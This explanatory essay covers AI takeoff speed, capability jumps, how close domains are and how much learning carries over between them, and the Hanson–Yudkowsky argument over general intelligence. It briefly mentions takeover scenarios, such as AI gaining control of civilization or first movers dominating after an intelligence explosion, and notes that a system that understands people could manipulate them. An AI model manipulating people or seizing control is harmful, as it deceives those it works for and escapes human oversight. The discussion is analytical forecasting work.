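# How disagreement about domain distance shapes predictions about AI takeoff and capability jumps

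## Takeoff, capability jumps and the distance between domains

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Predictions of its length range from days to decades, and people also disagree about how much warning the rest of the world would get. Part of the disagreement comes from different views of domain distance, which is how much further a system that is good at one kind of problem has to go to become good at another. People who think most of these distances are short, because one general ability serves nearly every subject, tend to expect AI to become broadly capable and dangerous quickly and with little warning. Those who think each subject needs its own tools, knowledge and practice tend to expect slower and more uneven progress.

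### What a takeoff forecast predicts

A complete forecast would cover the date and speed of takeoff and how evenly ability grows across skills. People who argue about takeoff often have only one of these in mind.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had until then given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecast covers only AI research, and how soon the same system or its successors would outdo people at surgery or diplomacy is a separate question.

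Takeoff speed is harder to pin down because people measure it differently. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, measures from some threshold of capability, often "human-level", to the point where the system is superintelligent and capable enough to control the fate of civilization. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects the main alternative definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the calendar time between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, calling minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades or centuries slow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses economic growth instead. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise, so even a slow takeoff in his sense would be an economic upheaval.

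The two measures of takeoff can give different results for the same events. If a laboratory's AI systems improved enormously in a few months but it kept them to itself, Bostrom's measure would show a fast takeoff while world output hardly changed. For this reason, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define takeoff in terms of capability and treat the spread of AI through the economy separately, as diffusion. They also distinguish takeoff from the date when human-level AI arrives, since someone can expect human-level AI very soon and still expect gradual progress from there.

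Another way to avoid the problem is to measure results. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" hard to pin down as endpoints, and proposes looking at physical technology instead. She would measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work.

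AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), whose authors have since revised their views, forecasts the time between AI milestones. It starts from an Automated Coder, which can replace a project's entire coding staff, and ends at superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Much better" means that the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance of covering that interval in under a year and a 60% chance of under three years. Any such estimate depends partly on a view about domain distance, because the first milestone concerns one skill and the last concerns nearly all of them.

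Evenness is the least developed of the three. Tobias Baumann, whose definition is also in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, expects AI to surpass people in some domains and not in others. He therefore considers "human-level" a poor starting point for measuring takeoff, and would track the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for. Eric Drexler, in the same collection, expects specialised systems to do each of a set of tasks better before any single system can do them all. Sarma and colleagues call abilities "jagged" when they are exceptional in some domains and weak in others. They point out that a jagged system could be dangerous, in cybersecurity or biology for instance, well before it counted as generally intelligent.

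A capability jump is narrower than a takeoff. It is a large gain in what AI can do within a short time, compared with the earlier trend. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, uses the term "discontinuity" for an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict. She measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the past rate. If a score had been rising by two points a year and one new system raised it by twenty, that would be a ten-year jump.

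How large a jump looks depends on the stretch of past used for extrapolation and on the measure of capability. Extrapolating from the eighteenth century's rate of technological progress would have given badly wrong predictions for the nineteenth. On the choice of measure, Sarma and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo on language models whose abilities had seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. The transitions looked sharp under pass-or-fail scoring, but the same abilities improved smoothly when the researchers scored the probabilities that the models gave to the right answers. Jumps also differ in breadth. A ten-year jump in chess is a very different event from a ten-year jump in fifty unrelated skills, and whether a narrow jump tends to bring a broad one with it depends on how far apart the skills are.

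### When two domains count as separate

Arbital's *Cognitive domain*, an entry in a reference work on AI alignment, defines a domain as a subject matter, or class of problems, that some algorithm or agent reasons about. In its example, a robotic car operates in the domain of driving legally and safely in a city, while the component that plots the route may operate in the much more abstract domain of finding low-weight paths between two points in a network with weighted links. Domains therefore nest, and one can draw them as large or as small as one likes. The route-planner's domain contains no cars, pedestrians or traffic laws. A program that is good at it could serve a telephone network just as well, so two subjects that look nothing alike may have a component in common.

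Domains X and Y are separate if a system can learn to reason well about X without needing to know about Y, or can learn to reason well about Y without knowing how to reason well about X. By this definition, arithmetic and accountancy are separate domains because a child can master arithmetic without knowing what a balance sheet is, even though nobody can become an accountant without arithmetic.

Any claim about how close two domains are holds relative to a class of algorithms. For a program that looks up stored answers in a table, every question is its own domain, because storing one answer doesn't help with the next. A vision system with a black-and-white camera could hardly tell a red car from a blue one of the same brightness, so "red cars" and "blue cars" may be one domain for it. When people argue about whether two subjects are close, they usually have in mind some natural or straightforward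 design for a learning system, and they may be thinking of different designs.

The claim also depends on background knowledge. Suppose a system already has a stock of general methods and facts, W, which it can bring to any subject in a larger set, Z. A domain X is distinct within Z if, given W, the system can reason well about X using ideas and knowledge that are mostly connected to each other and not to the rest of Z. For example, bridge design and ship design look separate if W includes mechanics and mathematics, because what remains to learn about bridges (soils, traffic loads) has little to do with what remains to learn about ships (buoyancy, waves). If W doesn't include them, the two subjects look close, because a newcomer to either must spend most of the effort learning the same physics.

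*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) faces the same difficulty in measuring intelligence. It defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some scope of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. A measure has to control for prior knowledge and experience, because with unlimited amounts of either, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks while having almost no ability to generalise. Similarly, a system's success in two domains shows that they are close only if one knows what it started with and how much practice it had in each.

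### Blue cars, red cars and three meanings of distance

Driving blue cars and driving red cars are about as close as two domains can be. For almost any task or prediction involving a blue car, the method that is simplest, fastest or easiest to discover also works on a red one. The full specification of an agent that can handle blue cars is probably almost identical to that of an agent that can handle red cars. An agent that has learned about blue cars also needs little or no further learning to handle red ones.

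The one exception is that an engineer could deliberately add parts that stop the agent from learning about red cars. The only extra work in converting it would then be finding and removing those parts, since the underlying domains would be as close as before. Anyone who hopes to keep an AI from learning a harmful skill that is very close to a useful one is therefore, in effect, hoping that the added parts never fail.

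"Distance" has three meanings in this example, and they are easy to conflate because all three distances are tiny between cars of different colours.

*Extra knowledge* is what a system good at X would still need to know to be good at Y. *Change of design* is how much of the system's machinery someone would have to rebuild. *Resources for further learning* are the time, data or computing power the system would need to go from being good at X to being good at Y.

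The distance between two domains can depend on whether it is measured by the extra knowledge, practice or redesign needed to move from one to the other. Learning the telephone directory of a new city takes a great deal of extra knowledge but no redesign, and a computer can do it with almost no resources. A cyclist who takes up the unicycle needs few new facts but many hours of practice. AlphaGo, the program that reached superhuman strength at Go, has no way of learning about telephones or human sleep, so it could never work out that a late-night prank call might weaken tomorrow's opponent. Discovering that tactic would require a change of design, and more practice at Go would not help.

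The difference matters when someone uses a test result to forecast what a system will be able to do. If a system fails every question about human psychology, the test shows a gap in its knowledge. The system might close that gap with an afternoon of reading, or it might need a new architecture, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

### Carry-over: putting a number on the cost of learning

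Of the three, the cost of learning is the easiest to express in figures. The notation that follows is this reference's own. Let L(Y) be the cost of learning Y from scratch, and L(Y given X) the cost of learning Y for a system that is already good at X. The carry-over from X to Y is the share of the cost that being good at X saves:

T(X to Y) = 1 − L(Y given X) / L(Y)

If Y takes 1,000 hours from scratch and 100 hours after X, then the carry-over is T = 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9. Carry-over is 1 if Y takes no further time after X, and 0 if X saves no time.

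Carry-over (T) depends on what the learner already knows. Suppose mechanics and mathematics take 600 hours to learn, and bridge design and ship design each take another 200. A complete beginner needs 800 hours to learn ship design, or 200 after learning bridge design, so T is 0.75. Someone who already knows mechanics and mathematics needs 200 hours to learn ship design, with or without bridge design, so T is 0. In both cases, a bridge designer still needs 200 hours to learn ship design. T measures how much X contributed, so to predict how soon a system could be good at Y, a forecaster also needs to know the remaining learning time.

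Carry-over between two domains can depend on which is learned first. Suppose arithmetic takes 200 hours to learn and accountancy takes 1,000, including the arithmetic. Someone who knows arithmetic still needs 800 hours to learn accountancy, so T is 0.2. Someone who knows accountancy already knows the arithmetic, so T is 1 in that direction. The saving is 200 hours either way, but T differs because it is the saving divided by the total time needed to learn the second domain.

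Actual learning can be more lopsided than that. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much 38 languages help or hinder each other when a model learns them in pairs. They measured how well a model did on a target language after training on 42 billion tokens (word fragments) of that language alone, then how many tokens a model trained on an even mix of the target and a source language needed to do equally well. If the second model needed 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the source made no difference and the score is zero. A lower count gives a positive score. If we count only the target-language tokens each model needed, carry-over is half the *ATLAS* score.

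Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B did not correlate significantly with how much B helped A (r = −0.11). French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, while Chinese and Farsi were highly asymmetric. The 42-billion-token target was the same for every language, so unequal totals, as in the arithmetic and accountancy example, do not readily explain the result. The result calls for some caution because the researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training signals. Their models also learned two languages side by side, with limited capacity to share between them, whereas in the formula, X comes first.

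Carry-over can also be negative. If Y takes 1,000 hours from scratch and 1,200 after X, because habits from X interfere, T is −0.2. Longpre and colleagues found significant interference between low-resource languages, such as Urdu and Pashto, and every other language they considered.

An older experiment comes closer still to the formula. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models on English text and then on Python code. They worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, had it started from nothing, to perform equally well. If D_F is the Python that the model actually saw and D_T the additional amount that its English saved it, then learning from scratch costs D_F + D_T and learning after English costs D_F, which gives

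T = 1 − D_F / (D_F + D_T) = D_T / (D_F + D_T)

Hernandez and colleagues plot carry-over as the fraction of effective data from transfer. For a model with 40 million parameters (adjustable weights) fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_T was about a thousand times D_F, so carry-over was about 0.999.

That figure holds only at a modest level of Python skill, so it gives limited support to the view that domains lie close together. When Python was scarce, the results followed a power law, D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38, where N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. Ten times as much Python raises D_T by a factor of only about 1.5, so the ratio of D_T to D_F drops from around 1,000 to around 150. Ten times as many parameters raises D_T by a factor of about 2.4. Relative to D_F, transfer between the same two domains therefore grows with model size and shrinks as the required skill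 in the target domain rises. When Python was abundant, transfer became negative for small models. Those trained first on English never caught up with those trained only on Python, an effect Hernandez and colleagues called ossification.

They tested transfer in one direction only, from natural language (in one variant mixed with other programming languages) to Python, and they did not vary the amount of pre-training. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) takes up both points and splits the distance in two. Its formula for a model's error is

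error = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

where p is the amount of pre-training data, f the amount of data from the target domain, E the error that no training can remove, and A, α and β constants to fit. As p grows without limit the term A × p^(−α) vanishes and G remains. G is the "transfer gap". If it is zero, enough preparation elsewhere would do the whole job. If it is large, only data from the target domain will bring the error down, however much the model has learned about other things. The two sides of the argument over domain distance could state much of their difference as a bet on the typical size of G.

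### From cars to aeroplanes, proofs and people

Nobody defends either extreme view of how far apart domains are. At one extreme, the view is that playing tic-tac-toe requires a mind general enough to do anything a human can, so any program that can play it is already dangerous. Some people seriously predicted something similar about superhuman Go, and AlphaGo proved them wrong. At the other extreme, the view is that a system for driving blue cars is useless for red ones, because no car belongs to both groups and the two groups never encounter exactly the same stretch of road. But a system that drives blue cars reliably has to handle roads and situations that nobody listed in advance, and driving red cars involves the same range of them.

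Between the two extremes, judging which domains are close depends on a theory of how thinking works, and informed people disagree. Three cases, all starting from an AI that is good at designing cars, show where they disagree.

The mildest example is whether an AI that designs cars well is by default very close to learning to design aeroplanes. Both tasks involve materials, control software and disciplined testing, but lift and stalling would be new to the AI. Few people would expect nothing to carry over, so the disagreement is about how much the AI would still have to learn.

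The distance between engineering and mathematical proof is harder to judge. People disagree about whether the first general AI to reach superhuman ability at engineering cars, including their software, would also be at least as good as people at inventing new proofs. The dispute is mainly about design. Some think that whatever makes a system that good at engineering would also work on theorems with little or no adaptation, while others think a superhuman engineer could be a quite different sort of machine from one that could have proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

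The distance between engineering and human psychology matters for safety because a system that understands people could manipulate them. A superhuman car designer would need some knowledge of psychology, since drivers get tired and distracted and buyers care how a car makes them look, but it could plausibly do without most of what it would need to manipulate people. Even if it lacks that knowledge, it may still be able to learn it easily, and for someone worried about manipulation, how easily it can learn may matter most.

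People's views on such cases depend mostly on two beliefs. One is about how far problems in different domains break down into the same subproblems. For example, city driving and telephone networks may both involve a search for efficient routes. The more subproblems two domains share, the more carries over from one to the other.

The other concerns whether applying a general learning ability to a subject is the natural way to become very good at it, or whether a purpose-built system would be easier to make and work better. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a general ability takes 5,000 hours to acquire and cuts the time needed for each domain from 1,000 hours to 100. A builder who wants only a car designer would need 1,000 hours by the specialised route and 5,100 by the general one. The general route takes less time in total only if the builder wants at least six domains. A person's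 estimate of domain distance thus rests partly on guesses about how much work it takes to acquire general ability and how many subjects its builders care about. Whether such an ability exists at all is the subject of a separate literature.

People who hold one of these two beliefs usually hold the other, but they don't have to. Someone may accept that engineering and mathematics have a lot in common at a deeper level and still expect the first superhuman car designer to be very bad at proofs, because its developers specialised it to save money. Someone else may think that subjects have little in common and still expect one general learning method to master them all, one at a time, each from its own large set of examples. Engineers could then use the same method for every subject without redesigning it, but they would have to collect a lot of data for each one.

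## The argument over whether there is a general intelligence

General intelligence is a central ability that lets a mind learn many domains it was not built for. The general-intelligence assumption is that such an ability exists and is the natural way to become very good at most important domains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has defended this assumption at length. Robin Hanson, an economist who spent nine years as an AI researcher, thinks intelligence is mostly a large collection of narrower tools. They argued about it on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and the dispute has since spread to the heads of AI laboratories.

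### What humans can do and chimpanzees cannot

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and the human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet humans build ships, prove theorems and send probes to other planets, while chimpanzees do none of these. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

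Instinct can't explain human skill at subjects like special relativity. An instinct evolves when a behaviour helps animals survive and reproduce over many generations, and being good at special relativity didn't help our ancestors do either. Human skill at a great many subjects must therefore come from something that evolved for other reasons. It would be a strange coincidence for one thing to work on so many subjects if they had nothing in common. This suggests that the subjects share underlying problems, or at least that people solve them in similar ways.

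The seemingly unrelated crafts of shipbuilding, blacksmithing and sword-fighting all require people to control their movements while correcting errors as they happen, and to assemble small routines into longer plans. If human brains do either of these things better than chimpanzee brains, people will be better than chimpanzees at all three, even though they have no instinct for any of them.

This reasoning leaves a lot open. The shared ability could be one algorithm, or several algorithms plus a bigger brain. A machine could learn as widely as humans do and still be weaker overall, because humans also have specialised equipment for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other. Nor does the ability extend to every problem, since no amount of intelligence can recover the input to a secure cryptographic hash. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, part of the online supplement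 to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also leave the ability undefined. They expect AI to acquire at some point whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack, but they offer no theory of what that is.

The argument's weak step is inferring that a single ability does all this from the fact that a single species can. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points out that humans are the only example, and one example can't show which human traits matter. Hands, speech and long childhoods also set people apart from other animals. Institutions and ways of passing on knowledge do too, and the same paper counts these among the preconditions of intelligence.

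### Do people underestimate what domains have in common?

Yudkowsky thinks that people who judge by appearances will underestimate how much domains share. An ancient Greek comparing a ship's captain with a smith would have noticed the ship and the anvil. He knew nothing of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, so he had no reason to think that both men relied on the same kind of error correction. Learning some neuroscience would have made the two jobs seem more alike to him. Nobody yet fully understands how the brain learns so many subjects, and Yudkowsky expects further discoveries to make domains seem more alike still.

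A rule of probability turns that expectation into a reason to change one's mind immediately. A consistent reasoner's present probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later:

P(now) = E[P(later)]

Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to the claim that engineering and mathematics share most of their underlying problems, but expects the next decade of brain research to raise that probability to 70% on average. They should already be at 70%. By this reasoning, people should believe in more common ground than they can identify.

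Without some limit, the argument would prove too much, since it would apply even to tic-tac-toe. Evidence about particular domains limits it, but that evidence is mixed. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson recalls that people in the 1960s thought a machine able to solve chess could certainly do anything. They overestimated how much chess has in common with other domains, and others later made the same mistake about Go.

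Brain research has found separate as well as shared machinery. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on LessWrong, describes prosopagnosia, in which people can no longer tell faces apart but can generally still recognise objects. In a much rarer condition, people lose the ability to recognise objects but can generally still tell faces apart. Our ancient Greek would probably have thought that recognising faces and recognising pots were one skill, and neuroscience would have led him to think they had less in common.

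Someone who knows about these cases can't be sure which way the next discovery will shift their view, so the rule gives them no reason to change it now. Yudkowsky's argument is still a good warning against judging by surface features, but it doesn't establish how far to correct or for which domains. He also suggests that people doubt general intelligence because they compare humans with each other instead of with chimpanzees, though he concedes that arguments about people's psychology are not evidence about how brains work.

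### Differences between people are a separate matter

IQ research compares people with each other, which is not the comparison at issue here, even though IQ looks like obvious evidence for general intelligence. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils' scores in French and English correlated at 0.67, so either score accounted for about 45% of the variation in the other (0.67 squared). From all the test results together, he constructed a common factor, now called *g*, that correlated with the French scores at 0.88.

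These figures describe differences among humans, who nearly all have the same basic cognitive equipment. A trait that everyone shares can't explain variation between people, so whatever lets humans and not chimpanzees learn physics could contribute nothing to differences in IQ. Yudkowsky makes the same point about flight. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, and would learn little from studying why some pigeons fly faster than others.

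A common factor could also exist without any general ability. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander lists schooling, childhood nutrition and lead exposure among the reasons people's mental abilities correlate. All of these would make test scores rise and fall together even if the brain had only separate tools for different tasks.

Alexander thinks "intelligence" is a useful concept in the way that "strength" is. Neither requires a hidden essence, only a lot of abilities that tend to go together. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strength of a person's two hands at 0.76. He extends the idea to successive AI models and to species, since humans outdo chimpanzees, and chimpanzees outdo cows, at a wide range of tasks. The comparison with strength also shows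 that abilities can correlate closely with almost no carry-over between them. Healthy people tend to have both strong arms and strong legs, but exercising the arms doesn't strengthen the legs.

### Hanson's alternative: many tools and a lot of culture

Hanson accepts that humans outdo chimpanzees at many things. He doubts that a single powerful ability explains this, or that anyone will find a comparably powerful design for machines.

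Hanson's doubts start from the history of innovation. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the two men's 2008 blog posts and a transcript of their 2011 debate. Hanson opened the 2008 exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools until it could take over the world. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood long before most people how computers could help users build better computer tools, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved the team, because effective tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that human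 brains had succeeded where Engelbart failed because their advances built on each other more strongly and their output fed back faster into further improvement.

In *Irreducible Detail*, Hanson makes a similar point about knowledge. He names five fields whose best theories imply that most details will stay hard to predict: thermodynamics, finance, cryptography, innovation and ecosystems. In finance, predicting the returns on particular assets would be so lucrative that few people can do it often. In cryptography, there seems to be no general way to break all codes, so code-breakers need detailed knowledge of particular codes and their weaknesses. Hanson adds intelligence as a sixth case. He thinks that brains and ordinary software are capable mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general. In his view, the architecture that organises the modules matters less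 than having more and better modules, though it makes some difference.

The comparison with other fields supports only part of this. It shows that knowledge takes a lot of work to acquire, but not whether each field requires a different ability to acquire it. No method breaks every code, yet the same person can learn to break codes, value companies and study ecosystems, given enough time for each. A single kind of learner could therefore do well in all of these fields, even in a world full of irreducible detail.

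By 2019, Hanson was also arguing from how value is distributed among tools. He told AI Impacts that in industry, schools and competition between nations, most of the total value lies in the many specific tools and relatively little in the most general ones, and that he expects the same of whatever makes minds intelligent. He suspects that academics think otherwise because they picture intelligence as the mathematician John von Neumann and assume that his mind was better in five ways rather than 100,000. But a list of tools may omit the ability in dispute. A list of a carpenter's saws and chisels, for example, covers most of what the carpenter could sell from the workshop but leaves out the carpenter's ability to learn to use a new tool.

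Hanson attributes human dominance over chimpanzees to culture. When a person works out how to make a fish hook, others can watch and copy, and the next generation starts with fish hooks. Chimpanzees have some culture, but too little for advances to accumulate. Humans had language, which made copying more precise, and free hands and wider ranges, which gave them more use for what they copied. Hanson believes that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of these advantages, and that humans crossed that threshold. He thinks a human who grew up without any culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee.

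Some simple arithmetic, with invented figures, shows how a small difference in copying could matter so much. Suppose that each generation invents 10 techniques and passes on a fraction r of those it already has. The stock S then settles where S = rS + 10, which gives

S = 10 / (1 − r)

The stock levels off at 20 techniques if r is 0.5, at 100 if r is 0.9, and at 1,000 if r is 0.99. If nothing is lost, it grows without limit. The species with 1,000 techniques is no more inventive than the one with 20, but it loses a smaller share of its techniques.

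Cultural accumulation considerably weakens the argument from chimpanzees. Achievements such as spacecraft came from thousands of years of accumulated work, so their size doesn't show how much human and chimpanzee brains differ. But culture still requires some difference in brains. Hanson accepts that chimpanzees probably lack something, given how hard it has been to teach them human culture. He suggests modest differences in observing others, mapping their actions onto one's own, and controlling fine movements. Someone with those abilities can learn almost any craft from a person who practises it, which is already a fairly general ability to learn.

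Hanson also says that chimpanzee and human brains have much the same architecture. If so, modest changes to an existing design were enough to produce everything humans have done since, and it is hard to rule out that modest changes to a machine could have a similar effect.

### The 2011 debate

In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson writes that the key issue was the size and power of undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics. He lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting very powerful insights of this kind, and answers each.

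| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People's mental abilities have a strong common factor, IQ. | The correlation could come from people choosing partners like themselves, from abilities that complement each other, or from some feature of brain chemistry. There is little reason to think that clever people have an architectural feature that others lack. |
| Human reasoning fails in many specific ways. | Every mind trades reliability and accuracy against speed and cost, and biases may do little harm in typical real choices. Cheaper computing will buy more reliability without any new architecture. |
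| Humans have completely dominated chimpanzees. | Humans accumulated insights through culture. Chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor work alongside them well enough to benefit. |
| Chimpanzees can't function as scientists in human society. | People with low IQs can't function at the top of society either, and nobody has reason to think they lack a special architecture. Chimpanzees don't even do simple jobs, because most animals refuse to take orders. |
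| The invention of science allowed progress in diverse fields. | Science needed enough people, communication and activity. Earlier attempts were probably too small. Brains did not have to change. |
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) focus on architecture and share little content. | They are a small community, and most AI researchers collect small insights. Academia also discourages the large team projects that would be needed to integrate a lot of content. |

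IQ is weak evidence, for the reasons already given. Human biases show that a better reasoner is possible, but not whether building one would take one insight or ten thousand. How researchers spend their time is mostly evidence of what they believe. Hanson's reply about science is convincing as far as brains are concerned, but the example still favours shared subproblems. Controlled experiments and careful measurement helped both chemists and doctors, which would be unlikely if chemistry and medicine had nothing in common.

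Yudkowsky compared the difference between a chimpanzee and a scientist to a phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't get you 90% of the person you're calling. He asked whether chimpanzees would make good scientists if people could domesticate them. Hanson answered that many jobs in scientific laboratories don't require much intelligence. That may explain why there are no chimpanzee laboratory assistants, but not why there are no chimpanzee physicists.

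The phone number analogy is a poor argument for a central ability, however. All the digits matter equally, and a caller with one wrong digit is missing only one small part. A mind made of a thousand tools could likewise fail as a scientist because it lacked one tool. The analogy does suggest that the last missing part can make an enormous difference, whether or not that part is general.

Hanson then gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare. He began with the economic literature on innovation, which attributes most value to many small improvements. Innovations with a wide scope are rarer and need more supporting innovations, and an improvement to intelligence itself would have the widest scope, because it would have to help with nearly every mental task.

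His next reason came from population history. Whatever first set humans apart raised the rate at which their population could grow, as farming and industry did later, but it did not immediately allow a larger population. He infers that all three changes worked mainly by spreading innovations further and faster, so any improvements in the brain must have mostly served that purpose. This evidence about brains is indirect, because a better general learner would also have had to wait for inventions to accumulate before it could feed more people.

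The third reason was the experience of older AI researchers, who tend to recognise each new architecture as a rearrangement of earlier ones. The fourth was Eurisko, a program by Doug Lenat that could modify itself. Its growth slowed and then stopped, and Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge. He then built Cyc, which had a great deal of knowledge but still did not learn fast by 2011. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence against Hanson. Hanson replied that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough, and that Lenat might have collected the wrong kind. Both replies are reasonable, but a theory that doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough can be defended after any number of failures.

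Hanson also argued that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, or when engineers combined many small contributions, as in IBM's quiz-playing program Watson. Alexander uses very similar evidence to support the opposite side. He cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that adding computing power and training data works better than trying to program understanding into a machine. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* concludes from this that a large enough network, cleverly arranged and with enough data, will do well at a very wide variety of tasks.

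If Alexander is right, breadth can come from scale, so a shortage of architectural breakthroughs is not evidence against it. Hanson's five reasons make it less likely that one team will find a secret design and leave everyone else behind, but they bear much less on how far apart domains are.

### Are humans general at all?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that humans can learn an unusually wide range of subjects. In late 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, denied that this makes them general. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said on a podcast, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people are highly specialised, even though they think of themselves as general. For instance, he said they are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves.

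Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he claimed that a general architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and AI foundation models approximate such an architecture. He was more impressed that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

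LeCun and three co-authors argue in a February 2026 paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), that people call humans general only because they define generality in human terms. They say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only compared with other humans, since writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. In reply to Hassabis, they say that even a brain that could in principle compute anything has finite memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They add that people don't notice this because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

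Neither side's standard reveals much about domain distance. Hassabis's standard counts a brain as general if it is an approximate all-purpose computer. A chimpanzee's brain may well meet that standard, and so would an old desktop computer with plenty of memory, so the standard doesn't explain why humans learn physics and chimpanzees don't. LeCun's standard is too strict, because it covers all possible functions, and the vast majority of them have no pattern that would make them worth learning. Car design, mathematical proof and human psychology all fall within the small fraction that remains, and they may be close together or far apart within it.

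Goldfeder and colleagues' second, more relevant argument is that specialised systems will beat general ones. It relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and has to guess the third. The rule "repeat the second digit" is right for four of the eight possible strings (000, 011, 100 and 111), and the rule "switch" is right for the other four. If all eight strings are equally common, neither rule beats a coin toss. But if the third digit matches the second 90% of the time, "repeat" is the better rule.

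The theorem thus rules out a method that works best in every conceivable world, but not one that works best in a world with patterns, and the real world has many. Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves none for each, but developers want AI to do a finite number of things.

Their practical evidence is stronger. Training a model on several tasks at once can harm its performance when the tasks compete for the model's capacity. Some large models send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, so their apparent generality depends partly on internal specialisation. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure system, made large gains with a design and training aimed at one scientific problem. They expect that an AI that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry won't match the best specialist AI at either. They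 may well be right about the best possible performance with given resources. But a system could fall short of the specialist AIs in every domain and still be better than any human in all of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as a goal for the field. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to the definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, but object to calling it general. They expect the complaint that this is only semantics, and reply that a misleading name can lead researchers to aim at imitating humans, which they consider far too limited a goal. That may be a good reason to change the name, but a machine that could quickly learn any human task is what people who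 expect short domain distances worry about.

### A general learner that builds specialised tools

Humans may have both a general ability to learn and many specialised tools that this ability produces. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts two hypotheses. Under the compact hypothesis, a single method works efficiently on most real problems, and improving it improves performance nearly everywhere. Under the ensemble hypothesis, a mind combines many narrow methods and may create new ones when it meets a new kind of problem.

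The essay tentatively concludes that the human brain is closer to an ensemble. People inherit regions for vision, speech and movement, and frequent practice seems to produce dedicated circuits for activities such as chess, typing and playing the piano. Experience can narrow these circuits further. At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But in people blind from birth, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading Braille, which suggests that a flexible process can build quite different tools from the same tissue.

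A reader's comment on the essay distinguishes two kinds of mind that the word "ensemble" could describe. One has a fixed set of tools and is stuck when none of them fits a problem. The other can make new tools, so it can solve a much wider range of problems, even without a single method for solving everything. Humans seem to be somewhere between the two.

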